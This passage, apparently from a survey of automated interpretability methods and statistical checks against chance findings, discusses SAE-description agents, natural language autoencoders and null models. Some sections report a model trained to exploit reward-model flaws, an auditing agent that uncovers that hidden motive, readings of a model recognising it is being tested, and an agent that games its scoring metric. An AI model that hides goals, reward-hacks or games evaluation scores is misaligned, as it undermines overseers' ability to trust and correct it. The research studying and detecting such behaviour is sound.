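The system found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and a little over two in the other models. These numbers depend on how GPT-4o worded its first description, because the algorithm groups sentences about the neuron rather than the texts that activate it. Three of the meanings for one Llama neuron were the town name "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town. Each is a special case of the next, so they could easily be counted as one meaning. For another neuron, the first description was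 about words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation.

### Finding features as well as describing them

In both of these systems, someone has to choose a feature or neuron first. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a second loop that looks for features related to a request such as "Spanish".

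An agent first collects prompts in labelled groups, for instance 500 in each of 20 languages, and records every SAE feature's activation on each prompt. After reducing the data with PCA, it links each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours and splits the graph into groups with many links within them and few between them. It then tests which features are more active in one group than in the others, and a language model discards those that don't seem specific to that group. The remaining features go to the other loop, which tests descriptions much as SAGE does.

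On the 20 languages, the graph recovered the true groups better than two standard clustering methods. Its adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for random grouping and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.32, compared with 0.13 and 0.12 for the other methods. The result seems fragile, because with 17 languages and 200 prompts in each, the index fell to about 0.03 and the default settings produced 271 groups. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller dataset.

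For five language families, the tests returned 8,353 candidate features, of which the language model kept 69. For the Semitic family, it kept 6 of 3,394.

The strongest evidence for the discovery loop comes from a comparison with manual work. Researchers at OpenAI had studied a small transformer, trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, and found four neurons that help it close quotation marks. The loop found two of them in under two minutes, whereas the manual work had taken about a day. It missed a third, which responds to both single and double quotation marks, because the prompts treated these as separate categories. It missed the fourth because it recorded activations at a different point in the network. The result therefore depended on how people had categorized the prompts and where they had chosen to record activations.

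The evidence for the description loop is weaker. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked an initial description against four revised ones and counted how often a revised description came first. This happened for 83 per cent of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79 per cent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64 per cent with GPT-4o mini. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would come first 80 per cent of the time by chance. That figure would be lower if the revised descriptions were nearly identical, down to 50 per cent if they always tied. The results for the two stronger models are therefore close to what chance could produce. With GPT-4o mini, the initial description came first more often than any single revision.

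### An audit of fifty descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne (2026), in *Automating interpretability with agents*, checked where automatic descriptions go wrong before they built an agent to improve them. They read descriptions of the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, generated with Delphi, EleutherAI's software for the one-pass method in the previous section. They judged that 19 of the 50 (38 per cent) failed.

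| Problem | Descriptions |
|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 |
| Described the input, though the feature is about the coming output | 7 |
| Factually wrong | 2 |
| Unclear or too long | 3 |

One wrong description was "short substrings" for a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u". One overlong description listed days of the week and times in 89 words, when 14 words about dates in formal event announcements would have been enough.

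Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, had a tool for each problem. It could read examples from the whole range of activations, write sentences to try to disprove its own hypothesis, see which output tokens a feature promotes, and steer the model. The agent did better on some features where Delphi had failed. For example, Delphi had attributed one feature to the word "on", but the agent correctly found that the feature responds to nouns related to television.

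However, the agent's average detection score over 27 features was 81 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for Delphi. Human experts who used Neuronpedia and could test prompts and steer the model scored 58 per cent. One expert found that a feature was active on "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and that description scored 59 per cent. Delphi's description of the feature, just "so far", scored 97.5 per cent.

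Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that many SAE features have no short, accurate description, so that no method could score much higher. Another explanation is that simple rules score well on the test because a language model can apply them easily, even when they leave something out. The agent's behaviour supports this explanation. For one feature, it tested four hypotheses and then spent 45 attempts rewording its description to gain 2 per cent. It rarely used the steering tool, because describing a feature's effect on the output didn't raise its score. Both the agent and Delphi scored lower than a simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring one.

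Parkhamchuk and Payne chose the criteria that the experts' descriptions had to meet, so the claim that these descriptions are better depends partly on their own judgement. But an automatic score that differs this much from the judgement of people who have investigated a feature is a poor target for an agent.

### Searching for a feature on request

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tests agents on a task that relies less on the wording of descriptions. An agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text or job postings, and has to find the feature that best represents it among the 131,072 features of an SAE. It writes its own test texts, up to 64 at a time, and sees either the most active features or the activations of features it names. It can repeat this without limit before submitting its answer. The benchmark has 20 tasks, all on Gemma-2-9B-IT.

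Tan and colleagues compare each answer with a reference feature that experts had chosen. The first score, Rank, measures how prominent the submitted feature is on texts that express the concept:

$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{exp}}}{r_f + r_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $r_f$ is the submitted feature's average position when all features are sorted by activation, and $r_{\text{exp}}$ is the reference feature's. If the reference feature averages 5th place and the submitted feature 45th, the score is 20. The Activation score is 100 if every text that expresses the concept activates the feature more than any text that doesn't. The Steering score measures how much more GPT-4o judges the concept to appear in the model's output when the feature is raised. The overall score is the average of the three.

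| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reference | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The table shows five of the ten agents. All ten were good at finding features that separate the concept from other text, but their features were much less effective for steering than the experts'. Part of this gap exists because Tan and colleagues took some of the references from a public list of features known to steer well. They also set the steering strength differently for the references and the agents' features.

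The Rank score can undervalue a good answer. For Portuguese, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a feature with a perfect Activation score and a Steering score of 88.8, slightly above the reference's 85.0. Its Rank score was only 4 because the feature's average position was about 49 times as far down the list as the reference's. Either feature might satisfy an auditor who needs a Portuguese detector.

The agents' notes are more informative than the totals. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a feature about cats, it found a candidate with an activation of around 33 on sentences about cats. It then measured 44 on "Copycat killer" and 25 on "Catalytic converter", concluded that the feature responds to the letters "cat", and rejected it. But on the Portuguese task, the same model submitted a feature even though it had measured a higher activation on an English sentence (4.5) than on the Portuguese original (3.8).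 When GLM-5.2 searched for a feature about clinical symptoms, it measured an activation of 70 on a medical history without symptoms and called this negligible in its report.

In these failures, the agents designed a suitable experiment but misread the result, which more searching would not have fixed. Kimi K3 scored highest overall with an average of 39 test texts per task, compared with 115 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the submitted feature's activations on the agent's own positive and negative examples could have caught the Portuguese mistake.

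### Translating activations into text

An agent of this kind needs a list of features or neurons to work through. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to describe a whole activation in prose. Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) must reconstruct the activation from a more readable form, which in an NLA is a text of fewer than 500 tokens.

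An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first is the verbalizer. A language model normally begins by looking up a vector for each token of its prompt, but here the researchers replace one of these vectors with the activation they want to understand. The verbalizer then writes a description $z$. The second part, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without seeing the original text or activation, and produces a vector of its own. Training both parts reduces the average of

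$$\|h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the activation, rescaled to length 1, and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns through ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns through reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true, and in some early experiments the verbalizer's text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a snippet of text and guesses what a language model would use to predict the next token. A penalty during the later training also helps keep the descriptions readable.

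The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it reconstructs every activation perfectly. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average squared error is 0.15, the fraction is 0.7. The measured fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4 after training on the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

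An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the question. The researchers then suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An SAE might have had a feature for Russian too, but the researchers would have had to notice it among thousands of others.

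### How much of the text is true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where they knew what information an activation should contain. The descriptions became more useful as training went on, though some gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification task. They also checked the descriptions for hidden codes that only the reconstructor could decode. Rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

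The descriptions that natural language autoencoders (NLAs) produce contain many invented details. For a text about Korean history, an NLA's description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims were right 64 per cent of the time for themes, 28 per cent for people and other entities, and 24 per cent for specific details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and putting more trust in a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens.

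They could check these claims against the text the model had read. No such check exists for claims about what the model is representing but not writing, such as whether it recognises that it is being tested, and this is what people most want to learn from an NLA. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for a general audience, reports signs of this recognition on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. To check such readings indirectly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, and separately steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested. The NLA's readings generally moved in the expected direction. This supports comparisons between conditions, but the percentages themselves mean little, because a conversation counted if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned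 testing.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result. It compares an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way with another trained on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The first explained 70 per cent of the variance and the second 68 per cent, although only 0.7 per cent of the second NLA's claims about the text were true. Even in the normal NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reinforcement learning.

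A good reconstruction is therefore very weak evidence that a description is true. This may be because both NLAs usually quoted the last token correctly, which could be enough to rebuild much of the activation. When the researchers trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, which is about the last token, it still explained 67 per cent of the variance. The false paragraphs may also vary with the text in ways that the reconstructor can learn to decode. The experiment used a small, older model and relatively little data, and the Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims despite a slightly worse reconstruction. Still, the result means that researchers have to measure accuracy separately for each NLA.

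Training also removed some errors from the descriptions. In another experiment, the researchers added to every summary a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

### An agent with an NLA

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave an NLA to an agent and tested whether it could uncover a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They used a fictional research paper to teach it 52 such flaws and trained it to act on 47 of them, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned the model and inspected its activations. To succeed, it had to find the common cause of the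 model's odd behaviour.

Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with an NLA but no access to the training data. Without an NLA it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools such as SAEs. In a typical success, the agent noticed a strange recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and found a description that mentioned known biases of reward models. The researchers had trained the NLA on general text but started it from a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the fictional paper.

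The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed in at least 85 per cent of attempts. The choice of layer also mattered, as an NLA for a later layer mentioned individual quirks but not reward models. When the agent could search the text that contained the fictional paper, it often found the answer with an ordinary search, and the NLA gave no further benefit.

NLAs take a lot of computation to run and train. An NLA uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing a 10,000-token conversation at a single layer would take about 5 million tokens. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

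### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers a specific question about an activation, such as what language the text is in. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name in 2025. Researchers train an oracle on activations and questions whose answers they already know, for instance because they told the model that produced the activations to discuss quantum mechanics. Researchers can train an NLA on any text because it needs no such answers, but its output may never mention the property they care about.

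Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles, some of them starting from an NLA's verbalizer. The ones that started from a verbalizer did better than an oracle with no earlier training in turning activations into text. However, a simpler form of earlier training that takes less compute, in which the model learns to reproduce the tokens just before the activation, often worked about as well.

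The oracles' scores shifted by up to 10 per cent when the researchers reworded a question. The oracles also invented answers. In a test involving a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave the unrelated explanation that users choose a certain name because it sticks in their minds. Such mistakes can be harder to spot than an NLA's because the question already suggests a plausible answer. An oracle that says "yes" when asked whether the model represents the user as Russian may be guessing, so an NLA's unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence.

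Both methods use a large language model to read the activation, and that model is much more likely than an SAE or a probe to add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat NLA descriptions as hypotheses and check them with other methods, such as steering or a search of the training data.

### What people still decide

In most of this work, people chose what to look for. Tan and colleagues named the 20 concepts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system needs prompts in labelled groups, and they leave searching without labels to future work. Even the agent that looked for the hidden motive was told in its instructions that there was a misalignment to find. NLAs reduce this dependence on people because they can reveal things nobody asked about. For the Russian answers, though, people had already noticed the strange behaviour and picked the conversations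 to examine.

People also decide what counts as success. For the hidden motive, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the automatic grader until its grades matched theirs. This decision matters because an agent can optimise the score it receives and neglect the qualities people want, as Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did.

Judging whether a finding is new is the hardest part of the search to automate. Researchers knew about the hidden motive, the reference features and the neurons for quotation marks in advance, so these tests measure how well an agent rediscovers them. An agent would get no credit on SAEScientist-Bench for finding an important pattern outside the list of concepts. The feature for conceptual parallelism may be such a discovery, but it was the researchers who recognised that the agent's explanation was worth reporting.

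## How do you tell a real pattern from chance?

An automated search can return thousands of candidate patterns, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's did for five language families. Some will be flukes, and it helps to know roughly how many before examining the candidates.

### Testing many units at once

Suppose someone tests every neuron in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 for a relationship between its activation and whether a text is about sport. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of observing a relationship at least this strong if none exists. Scientists often accept a result when p is below 0.05. With 458,752 neurons, about 23,000 would pass by chance even if no neuron's activation were related to sport.

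The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests:

$$\frac{0.05}{458{,}752} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-7}.$$

With the corrected threshold, the chance of even one false hit is at most 5 per cent, whether or not the neurons are correlated. But the corrected threshold also rejects weak patterns. With 1,000 texts, a neuron passes the ordinary threshold if its correlation with the topic is about 0.06, but it needs about 0.17 to pass the corrected one. With 10,000 texts, about 0.05 is enough, so someone who can easily record more activations loses little by using the corrected threshold.

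For a shortlist, a few false hits usually do no harm. Researchers can then control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false hits among the results they accept. The standard method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k\,q}{m},$$

where $q$ is the share they will tolerate. They accept the first $k$ results. With ten tests and $q = 0.1$, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on. If the five lowest p-values are 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.034 and 0.09, and the others are above 0.1, the first four pass. Under Bonferroni only the first would.

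The table shows the difference for Llama if 1,000 neurons really do respond to sport, strongly enough to pass every threshold.

| Rule | Threshold for p | Expected false hits | Share of accepted neurons that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 22,888 | 96% |
| False discovery rate of 10% | 0.00024 | 111 | 10% |
| Bonferroni | 0.00000011 | 0.05 | almost 0% |

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied false discovery rate control to an SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to find which of the 512 most active features help predict whether a sentence from a film review is positive. For each feature, a program generated a "knockoff", an artificial column of activations with the same correlations to the other features but no extra information about the review. A regression then predicted the sentiment from the real features and the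 knockoffs together. If a feature is irrelevant, its knockoff is as likely as the feature itself to get the larger weight. The number of knockoffs that outweigh their features by a given margin therefore estimates how many features outweigh their knockoffs by that margin through chance.

At a false discovery rate of 10 per cent, 129 features passed, which means that at most 11 knockoffs outscored their features by the margin a feature needed to pass. Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75 per cent are noise or spurious correlations. A feature can fail because another feature already carries the same information, because its effect is too weak to detect in 4,096 sentences, or because it represents something real but unrelated to sentiment. The 10 per cent is also only approximate, because the method generated the knockoffs as if activations followed a bell curve, which poorly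 describes a feature that is active on 5 per cent of sentences.

### Testing on fresh data

These corrections require a full count of the tests, but testing the finished hypothesis on new data does not. If all of Llama's neurons were independent and unrelated to sport, the strongest correlation among them would still typically be about 0.15 in the first 1,000 texts. On another 1,000 texts, the same neuron's correlation would most likely be within 0.06 of zero. The researcher also corrects for far fewer tests in the second round. With a shortlist of 20 neurons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025.

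The new data have to be independent of the old. Two tokens from the same article share a topic, an author and many words, so setting aside whole documents is safer than dividing tokens at random.

Fresh data don't solve the problem for clusters, though. Buja, Cook and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics*, warn against noticing two clusters in a plot and then "confirming" them with a test for a difference between two groups. If we draw 100 numbers from a single bell curve and split them at the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, and a standard test gives such a difference a probability of less than one in a billion billion. If we split 100 new numbers at the same point, the halves will differ by about as much. To find out whether there are really two clusters, we have to run the whole procedure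 on data known to have only one and compare the results.

### Null models

Data like these, which lack the pattern by construction, are a null model. The most common kind comes from shuffling labels. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), for example, examines probes that predict, from a model's residual stream, how likely each hidden state of a random process is, given the sequence so far. It describes a check that shuffles these probabilities among the training examples, so that each activation has the wrong target, and refits the probe with the same settings. The test examples keep their correct targets. If a probe trained on shuffled targets did nearly as well as the real one, the real probe's success would be little evidence that the residual stream encodes these probabilities.

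To get a p-value, a researcher repeats the shuffle $B$ times and counts how often the shuffled result is at least as good as the real one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as good}}{B + 1}.$$

If a probe is right 80 per cent of the time and 2 of 100 shuffled probes do at least as well, p is 3/101, or 0.03. The lowest possible value with 100 shuffles is 1/101. This is too high for testing every neuron in Llama, because getting below the Bonferroni threshold would take more than nine million shuffles. A common shortcut is to record only the highest correlation of any neuron in each shuffle. A neuron whose real correlation is above all 100 of these maxima has a p-value of about 0.01, already corrected for the number of neurons.

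A shuffled-label baseline is often too easy to beat, because beating it shows only that the activations and labels are somehow connected. Other null models rule out other explanations.

| Null model | What it keeps | Conclusion if the real result is no better |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the frequency of each label | The connection may be due to chance |
| Random directions | The trained network and the texts | The neuron or direction may be nothing special |
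| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the texts | The pattern may not come from training |
| Random weights after trained word vectors | The vectors the network looks up for words | The later layers may add nothing |

The annotators used the second kind when they found patterns in BERT's random directions as often as in its neurons. Heap and colleagues' SAEs for random networks are an example of the third.

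### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs, because the analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) describes a similar experiment on a BERT model whose weights were all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence and found the principal components of every layer. Some components correlated (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive. The researchers deliberately left out any correction, and they don't expect these correlations to survive one.

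A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance, even on sentences outside its training set. This result survives a correction for multiple tests. The likely reason, which Heap and colleagues also gave for SAEs, is that each word has its own vector even in a random network, so a probe can learn to tell "awful" from "wonderful". The activations therefore contain information about sentiment even though the network never learned anything about it.

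Méloux and colleagues then compared the trained BERT with 100 random copies, using 1,000 sentences. Sentiment probes on every layer of the trained network clearly beat guessing, but the test couldn't distinguish them from probes on the random copies on any layer. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers and a larger sample might have confirmed it. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, probes on the trained network's middle layers did beat those on the random copies, though by much less than they beat a simple baseline.

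A third experiment tested probes that predict a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's activations on the place's name. Some researchers have taken the success of such probes as a sign that the model has a map of the world. In Pythia-160m, the word vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, before any layer processed them. When Méloux and colleagues passed these vectors through layers with random weights, the $R^2$ fell to about 0.38. The trained layers improved it slightly, and by the last layers it was much higher than with random weights. The trained layers therefore add some spatial information, but much of the apparent map is already in the word vectors. Those vectors are also learned in training, so this null model can only show what the later layers add.

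Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways an explanation can go wrong. The first is estimation error, which includes unlucky samples and missing corrections. The second is poor fit, such as when even the best short description of a polysemantic neuron predicts its activations badly. The third is that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. If two units both copy the input and either is enough to produce the output, an explanation that includes only the first unit fits the network's outputs as well as one that includes only the second. The fourth is a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes the probed property.

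More data and a stricter threshold help only with estimation error. A null model would have exposed the mismatch in the random BERT, but choosing between explanations that fit equally well takes a different kind of experiment, such as changing one unit at a time. Méloux and colleagues consider this choice the deepest of the four problems. They say their recommendations are not meant for exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

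### Hiding the real plot among fakes

Attaching a p-value to a pattern someone noticed in a plot is harder, because they did not say in advance what they were looking for. Buja and colleagues solved this with a test modelled on a police line-up. A program makes 19 null plots, for example by shuffling one variable against the other, and puts the real plot in a random position among them. A viewer who has never seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real data contain no pattern, the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot, so a correct pick has a p-value of 0.05.

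The viewer doesn't need to say beforehand what would count as different, or explain the choice afterwards. Any kind of oddity that might stand out in the real plot has 19 chances to appear in the null plots too, so the test corrects for all kinds at once. A researcher can take the test alone if the program hides the real plot's position, but only once, because they will probably recognise the plot after that.

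With several viewers the evidence can be much stronger. If each of $K$ viewers has a one in 20 chance of picking the real plot, the probability that at least $k$ of them do so is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{K} \binom{K}{i}\, 0.05^{\,i}\; 0.95^{\,K-i}.$$

For three out of five viewers, this is about 0.001. The formula assumes that the viewers' choices are independent, but if they all see the same 20 plots, one odd null plot can attract several of them. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) uses an adjusted version for this reason.

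One example from Buja and colleagues closely resembles a table of activations. It has measurements of 3,571 genes for 72 patients with three types of leukaemia. An algorithm searched for the two-dimensional projection that best separates the three types, and the plot showed three distinct groups, but so did most of the 19 plots with shuffled labels. With so many genes and so few patients, the algorithm can nearly always find a projection that separates the groups, even when the labels are random. The real plot had the clearest separation of the 20, so the types probably do differ, but someone who saw only that plot would have greatly overestimated the evidence.

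If a neural network layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, there is almost always a direction in its activations that perfectly separates any two groups of those inputs, however arbitrary. For example, a layer of BERT has 768 units, so we could label 300 sentences by tossing a coin and still find a direction that gets every label right, and a plot along that direction would look convincing.

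Nobody seems to have published a line-up test of activation plots. It would suit them well, because many patterns in such plots have no standard numerical test, and *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) recommends line-ups for that situation. The main difficulty is deciding how to make the fake plots. For the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts, shuffling the counts among the tokens would make the test too easy, because PCA can turn any smooth sequence of averages into a curve. The shuffled averages would be nearly the same, so the fakes would show shapeless clouds and every viewer would pick the real plot. Random walks with 150 steps would be better fakes, and so would the same averages from a network with random weights. For a UMAP plot, one could generate random data with the same variances and correlations as the activations and run UMAP on them with the same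 settings.

Finding impartial viewers is another obstacle. *EVM* (2023), which presents a tool for checking statistical models during visual analysis, calls the need for them impractical. A computer can replace them for some kinds of plot. In *Automated Assessment of Residual Plots with Computer Vision Models* (2024), a vision model scores each plot on how far it departs from what the null model would produce, and the real plot counts as showing a pattern beyond chance if it scores higher than all 19 fakes. The vision model can also score hundreds of fakes, more than a person could view without tiring, which allows p-values far below 0.05.

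The closest equivalent to a line-up for activations uses text instead of plots. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a language model reads an NLA's description of an activation and tries to pick the true account from a set of alternatives. The baseline is its score when the descriptions are shuffled. In one version of the task, descriptions from two NLAs closed 73 and 77 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while a list of the most likely next tokens closed only 6 and 21 per cent. These results suggest that the descriptions contain information specific to each activation, even though many of their details are invented.

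### A worked example with Python code

Wilam's study of calibrated concept profiles combines many of these checks. It aims to measure how strongly each of the 147,456 neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small model trained on code, responds to a given element of Python, such as a "for" loop.

Wilam generates the prompts with a program instead of collecting them. The program varies everything around a loop, from variable names to neighbouring statements, at the rates found in 253,398 files of public Python code. There are three sets of prompts:

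- Set A contains the word "for" as the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same word in another role, for instance in a comment or a string.
- Set C is ordinary code, without regard to loops.

For a neuron with an average activation of $\bar{a}_A$ on set A and $\bar{a}_B$ on set B, and a standard deviation of $\sigma_C$ on set C, the entry in the profile is roughly

$$\frac{\bar{a}_A - \bar{a}_B}{\sigma_C}.$$

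If a neuron averages 0.9 on loops and 0.4 on the word alone, and its ordinary spread is 0.2, its score is (0.9 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 2.5. Subtracting the average on set B removes the neuron's response to the word itself. The spread varies with position in the code, so Wilam computes it separately for 20 kinds of position, such as a keyword in the first fifth of a prompt.

Wilam then draws sets A and B a second time and computes a second profile. Both draws use the same eight basic forms of loop, with different names and surroundings. If $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of the two profiles, the distance between them is

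$$d = \sqrt{2(1-\cos)}.$$

This distance, $d$, is the unit of noise. For example, if the profiles for two stages of training are $3d$ apart, they differ three times as much as the profiles from two draws of the prompts.

The vectors had 147,456 entries, and their median similarity between the two draws was 0.986. But copies of the model with random weights had a similarity of 0.71, so much of the agreement comes from the prompts and the architecture rather than from training. A probe's accuracy can mislead in the same way, because a probe applied to the neurons of an untrained model could still tell set A from set B 80 per cent of the time.

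Before using the profiles, Wilam ran nine checks on the method. Some covered all 188 elements of Python in the study. Others needed the activation for each prompt, which Wilam had stored for only 31 of those elements.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement between the two draws | Median similarity of 0.986 |
| Number of prompts needed for a stable profile | 56 of 720 (median) |
| Effect of longer prompts | Small for most elements, but 49% of neurons affected for "for" and 55% for "with" |
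| Effect of changing the mix of surroundings | Median shift of 2.34 noise units |
| Accuracy of the error margins | Too narrow for 33 of 188 elements |
| Match between the neighbouring statements in sets A and B | Outside the planned limit for all eight elements that have this check |
| Shuffled A and B labels | Real profile at least 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones |
| Two halves of the same set, compared as if they were A and B | Real profile at least 6.0 times the 95th percentile |
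| Effect of a minimum value for the ordinary spread | At most 0.035 noise units |

Only the two null models in the table have a pass mark, and all 31 elements passed both by a wide margin, so these profiles are very unlikely to be just noise. The other seven results only restrict what one can claim, so none of them could have stopped the study. That seems lenient for the match between sets A and B, which missed its target. Correcting the mismatch moved the profile for "for" by about 3 noise units and the one for "with" by 5.5.

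Changing the mix of surroundings also changed most profiles more than drawing a second sample did. A claim such as "these neurons respond to loops" therefore depends on which loops are meant, and most studies of neurons don't report this. Even how positions were divided up affected which neurons had the highest entries.

Wilam calls the top 5 per cent of neurons in a profile its carriers. The carriers for the "for" loop overlapped by 87 per cent between the two draws, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. They overlapped by only about 25 per cent with the carriers for "for" in a comprehension, which is a compact way of building a list. The model evidently processes the two uses of the word differently.

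As a final check, Wilam set the carriers to zero and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from zeroing random sets of the same number of neurons. By the end of the main training, zeroing the carriers did more damage than zeroing the average random set for 14 of the 16 elements tested. Only 8 elements were individually significant when each was compared with 320 random sets and the results were corrected for 16 tests. The lowest possible p-value was 1/321, and 16 times that is just under 0.05, so an element could pass the strictest step of the correction only if zeroing its carriers did more damage than zeroing any of the 320 random sets.

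The method can't discover a concept that nobody has named, and Wilam has tried it on only one model and one programming language.

### Repeating the result

Repeating a test on independent data eliminates most chance findings. Of the 23,000 neurons that pass a test at p below 0.05 by luck, about 1,150 would pass again on a second data set and about 57 of those on a third. Replication also shows how far a result extends, as it did for the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed with the data set.

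A result about a neuron is harder to replicate in a new network. If researchers retrain the same architecture from different random weights, there is no reason to expect neuron 1929 to do what it did before. They have to match neurons across the two networks by comparing responses to the same inputs, and there may be no good match. Neurons can also change roles as a single network continues to train. In Wilam's study, late in the closely spaced part of the record, profiles from points only 1,000 training steps apart typically differed by 3.6 noise units. A list of the neurons that respond to loops may therefore be out of date after a little more training.

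Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, suggest looking for the level at which a result is stable. They cite work in which the overall algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. They also cite Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable SAE features can span stable planes. The ring of weekdays, which has appeared in several language models, is another example.

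This is sensible advice, but it makes it easy to turn a failed replication into an apparent success. If the neuron doesn't reappear in the second network, a researcher can look for a direction, then a plane, then some similarity in the algorithm, and each additional search makes a chance match more likely. It is better to decide what has to reappear, and how close the match must be, before training or examining the second network.

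Replication also does not rule out artefacts that all networks share. A probe would probably again predict sentiment from an untrained BERT if the test were repeated with new random weights and new film reviews. Each replication therefore needs its own null model, and an effect that appears in ten trained networks is convincing only if it is weaker or absent in ten networks with random weights.

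## How do you tell whether the network uses the pattern?

A pattern can pass every check against chance even if the network doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) points out that finding information in a layer with a probe doesn't explain how the model uses that information to produce an output.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network small enough to show how this can happen. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden units and adds them up with fixed weights:

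$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3.$$

The output always equals the input. A probe could read the input perfectly from unit 1, but unit 1 has an outgoing weight of zero, so it has no effect on the output.

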